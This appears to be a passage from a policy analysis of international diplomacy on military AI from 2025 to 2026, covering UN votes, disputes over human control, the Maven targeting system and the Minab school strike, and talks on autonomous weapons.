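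China asked all countries, especially the major powers, not to seek "absolute military superiority" through AI. The United States had just promised to lead the world in exploiting military AI, so China presumably had Washington in mind. China did not explain how to distinguish absolute superiority from an ordinary military advantage, or how states would verify restraint. Germany wrote that its armed forces were examining AI as a way to gain superiority in information and decision-making.

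### Human control

Nearly all the governments wanted people to remain responsible for the use of force, but they described the human role in different ways. Mexico, Norway and Peru insisted on "meaningful human control". Peru had also endorsed the Declaration, so it saw no conflict between the Declaration and meaningful human control. Germany preferred a "framework of human control", which combines technical and legal limits on how an algorithm may operate with an element of human judgment.

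The Netherlands agreed with much of the American reasoning. It argued that more human control does not guarantee more responsible AI, and that the right amount depends on the system and the circumstances. The United States had said much the same in 2018. But the Dutch insisted that states must retain "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States, in its 2025 paper, criticised the rival phrase and did not offer one of its own.

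Russia rejected the term "meaningful human control" even more firmly than the United States did, and it also rejected "context-appropriate" control and several related terms. But it was more specific than the United States about what control might involve, listing limits on the types of targets, on how long and where a system operates, and on the scale of its use, as well as the ability to switch it off. The ICRC wants to make similar limits on autonomous weapons legally binding. Russia would let each state choose its own methods, so the list commits it to little, but it suggests that a government can discuss practical limits without first settling on a term for human control.

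### The Secretary-General's recommendation

In his own conclusions after the summary, Guterres accepted that military AI could make operations more accurate and reduce human error. He said states had set an important baseline by affirming that international law applies, but still had to resolve important questions about how it applies. He urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also repeated his view that machines with the power and discretion to kill people are "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant".

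In paragraph 66 of his report, the Secretary-General recommended that states use the General Assembly session starting that September to take concrete steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. His reasons were that states had discussed the subject largely outside the UN, and that the Assembly had a good record of setting up inclusive talks on emerging technologies. The case for including all states is strong, since the governments most likely to fight one another with these systems do not all attend the same meetings.

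Including all states would also make agreement harder. Russia and Iran both rejected the idea of "responsible" use, which the REAIM documents and the Declaration depend on. Iran wanted to replace the word with "peaceful", which doesn't fit well in a discussion of weapons. A UN group could spend years debating terms, as the Geneva group has. The United States did not make this argument against a new process, though it could have.

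Guterres did not say that the process should draft binding rules, so the American objection to a "regulatory" process did not strictly apply to it. But the United States went further that November and voted against a follow-up resolution that provided for informal exchanges, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

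## What the United States did next, late 2025 to 2026

### The votes of 2025

The follow-up resolution, sponsored like the first by the Netherlands and South Korea, asked for little more than three days of informal talks. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the First Committee, explains that the talks would be open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. Under the mandate published by UNODA, states would "further share perspectives" on the Secretary-General's report and possible next steps, and UNODA would write a factual summary for the First Committee in autumn 2026. The sponsors did not propose a working group or ask anyone to draft rules.

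The First Committee approved the draft, L.46, on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

The change of position persuaded hardly any other state except Israel, which had told the UN earlier in the year that it valued inclusive talks. Support grew from the 159 votes in favour of the Assembly's first resolution. Bruun and colleagues count 66 co-sponsors besides the Netherlands and South Korea, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Poland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

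The Assembly voted on two related resolutions the same day, and the United States opposed both:

| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting no with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
| Lethal autonomous weapons (80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
| AI in nuclear command and control (draft L.56) | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom |

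According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate the weapons altogether. The United States, Britain and France all voted against this, although in 2022 they had jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because Britain and France had made the same promise and voted the same way, the vote alone is weak evidence that the United States had abandoned it. Klare connected the American vote to President Trump's wish to win a race for dominance in AI, which may be part of the explanation but doesn't account for the British and French votes.

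### From over-regulation to sovereignty

The United States explained its opposition to L.46 in its *Explanation of vote*. The statement again used the phrase "gold standard", this time for how the United States uses AI "in all domains, including the military". In support, it said that the Department of War had issued a policy on autonomous weapons and adopted ethical principles for military AI before any other armed forces. Adopting a policy first does not make it better than later ones, and the statement, like the submission, did not compare US rules with any other country's.

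The objection to the UN changed much more. In its submission, the United States had opposed a new regulatory process and promised to stay in multilateral talks. Now it promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegation feared that the resolution would lead to "centralized control" over the technology and over American troops, and called attempts to determine the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty". It repeated the warning about innovation in half a sentence and left out the arguments about the Law of War, civilian lives and vague standards that had made up much of the submission.

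The American argument is wrong as a description of resolution 80/58, because three days of talks control nobody and a treaty would bind only the states that chose to join it. It is better as a prediction. Bruun and colleagues also saw the talks as a possible step towards the "dedicated and inclusive process" that the Secretary-General had recommended. Discussions on autonomous weapons had also begun informally, and by September 2025, more than a decade later, 42 states were ready to negotiate an instrument. A government that wants no UN rules on military AI therefore has some reason to object early. But the Assembly decides by majority, so the American vote could not stop the talks.

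The United States accepts some UN forums on security and technology. In the same statement, the delegation joined the consensus on a cyber security resolution and recognised the "significance" of the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on that subject. It complained about possible costs and about references to gender in an earlier report, but it did not call the forum a threat to sovereignty or explain why three days of talks on AI were more dangerous.

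The new objection also covered civilian AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, over strong American objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel's mandate covers only non-military uses, so the United States could not have been objecting in order to protect soldiers.

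### The Political Declaration after March 2025

The delegation said it would welcome "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". It did not mention the Political Declaration in November, although the Declaration was designed for such engagement and the United States had recommended it as a forum in its submission.

It is unclear what happened to the Declaration after March 2025, when it had 58 endorsing states. The participating governments had planned to meet again that year. In their review of the year's diplomacy on military AI, Bruun and colleagues mention the Declaration as one of the initiatives in the Secretary-General's report but do not describe any meeting. The work may have continued anyway, since American officials had wanted a forum where governments could talk privately, and a general review could easily omit a working group. The endorsements also don't depend on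 meetings, because each government made promises about how it would manage its own armed forces.

### The summit in A Coruña

The United States and China did not endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI at the third REAIM summit, which took place outside the UN in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The organisers had postponed the summit from September 2025. Officials from 85 countries considered the declaration, and BTW Media reported that only 35 of the countries endorsed it. Its 20 points included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

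Capacity saw the two refusals as a sign of deep geopolitical tension. This is plausible for China, which also didn't endorse the Seoul blueprint in 2024, but less so for the United States, which did. The objections the United States raised in November 2025 don't apply well to the summit either, because REAIM is not a UN body, its declaration was not binding, and the United States already requires training and tests for its own autonomous weapons.

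The wording on human control may have been one obstacle. BTW Media listed "maintaining human control over AI systems" among the principles, and the United States had spent the previous year criticising "meaningful human control". The new administration may also have had less interest in joint declarations than the old one. Neither explanation accounts for the other 48 countries that did not join. More than 60 had endorsed the Seoul blueprint, so the loss of support went well beyond the United States.

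### Maven and the Minab school strike

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested American practice. US forces used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir, to help identify targets, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is more than 40 an hour, although many people can check targets at the same time, and planners may have chosen some of them long before.

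One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

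Outdated intelligence can mislead a human planner as easily as a computer, so the strike does not show that AI picked out the school. But it does expose a gap in the case for the "gold standard". Directive 3000.09, the autonomy policy that the United States often cites, was written for weapons, not for software that recommends targets to people. Resolution 79/239 was mainly about that second kind of military AI. The Department's ethical principles apply to such software but are much more general.

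The claim is harder to check because the Pentagon's findings are not public. Under the Declaration, which American officials drafted, personnel should have enough training to resist automation bias. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approved the strike had that training or enough time to use it.

The speed of the campaign is also relevant to the submission's claim that military efficiency "will save lives". If an army attacks ten times as many targets, each attack must kill, on average, a tenth as many civilians to keep the total from rising.

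### The talks in June 2026

The informal talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. Klare reported that they were the first UN meeting of this kind on military AI and that the United States did not attend. The official agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), began with an introduction to resolution 80/58 and the Secretary-General's report.

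Experts described how armed forces use AI in targeting and in software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants warned that faster combat leaves less time for informed judgment, which makes escalation and civilian deaths more likely. Many also insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The participants discussed a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus on any of these, but largely agreed that more talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider what the General Assembly might do next.

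Russia had also voted against the talks, but it sent a representative, who firmly opposed any binding measures. The United States could have done the same. By staying away, it avoided giving credibility to a process it had rejected, but it also missed a chance to repeat its warning that a badly worded ban could outlaw existing missile defences. Some people in Geneva were discussing a ban of that kind.

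In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) thought the talks could lead to a permanent forum that brings the scattered discussions together. They did not expect this to be easy, given the many existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance. It is unclear whether the First Committee voted on another resolution about military AI that autumn.

### Autonomous weapons

The United States continued to take part in the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, as it had promised in its submission. The Group had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of an instrument, which might or might not be legally binding. In 2025 the Group spent ten days on a draft text. Bruun and colleagues describe the arguments in some detail.

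One disagreement was over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. The United States, China, Israel and Russia wanted to keep it. Most states wanted to remove it, fearing a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage property without killing anyone. The Group then considered a compromise, suggested by the ICRC, that would keep the word but make clear that the description also covers such weapons. The United States initially supported the compromise.

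The draft also contained a possible answer to the dispute over "meaningful human control". Its phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", includes both rival terms, and most states accepted it. The United States argued that control and judgment are useful guidance for obeying the law but that the law does not already require them. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC considered them implicitly required. This disagreement is more precise than the submission's complaint about vague standards, but better wording is less likely to resolve it because the two sides disagree about what the law requires.

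In resolution 80/57, the Assembly urged states to complete the Group's work "with a view to future negotiations". The United States had supported the equivalent resolution in 2024 but voted against this one. Bruun and colleagues thought the likely reasons included the change of administration, growing geopolitical tension and objections to the text.

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was to make the next decision. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that the United States was likely to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots told him that 130 countries supported a binding instrument and that only about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed one.

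The conference ended early on 21 November after overnight negotiations. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the chair, Julien Thöni, announced that the 128 states taking part would begin to draft an international instrument over the next two years. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers had weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be binding. Human Rights Watch called the results "disappointing".

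ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) went further, saying the effort to set rules had "run aground". That seems too strong, since states had spent years unable to agree even to start drafting. But a state that opposes binding rules can still refuse them in two years.

The United States stayed away from three days of talks in June but reluctantly went along with two years of drafting in November. The most likely reason is that the two forums make decisions differently. The weapons convention works by consensus, so the United States can block a result it doesn't want, while in the General Assembly other states can outvote it. If so, the United States objects less to discussing limits at the UN than to discussing them where it has no veto.

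### A spoken understanding with China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks records this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

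The difference between the two versions matters because a person can be involved in a decision without having much control over it. Without an agreed text, neither government can show that the other has broken its promise. Still, China had never endorsed the Political Declaration, and if both governments are sincere, a vague promise between the two strongest military AI powers could matter more than a detailed one among allies.
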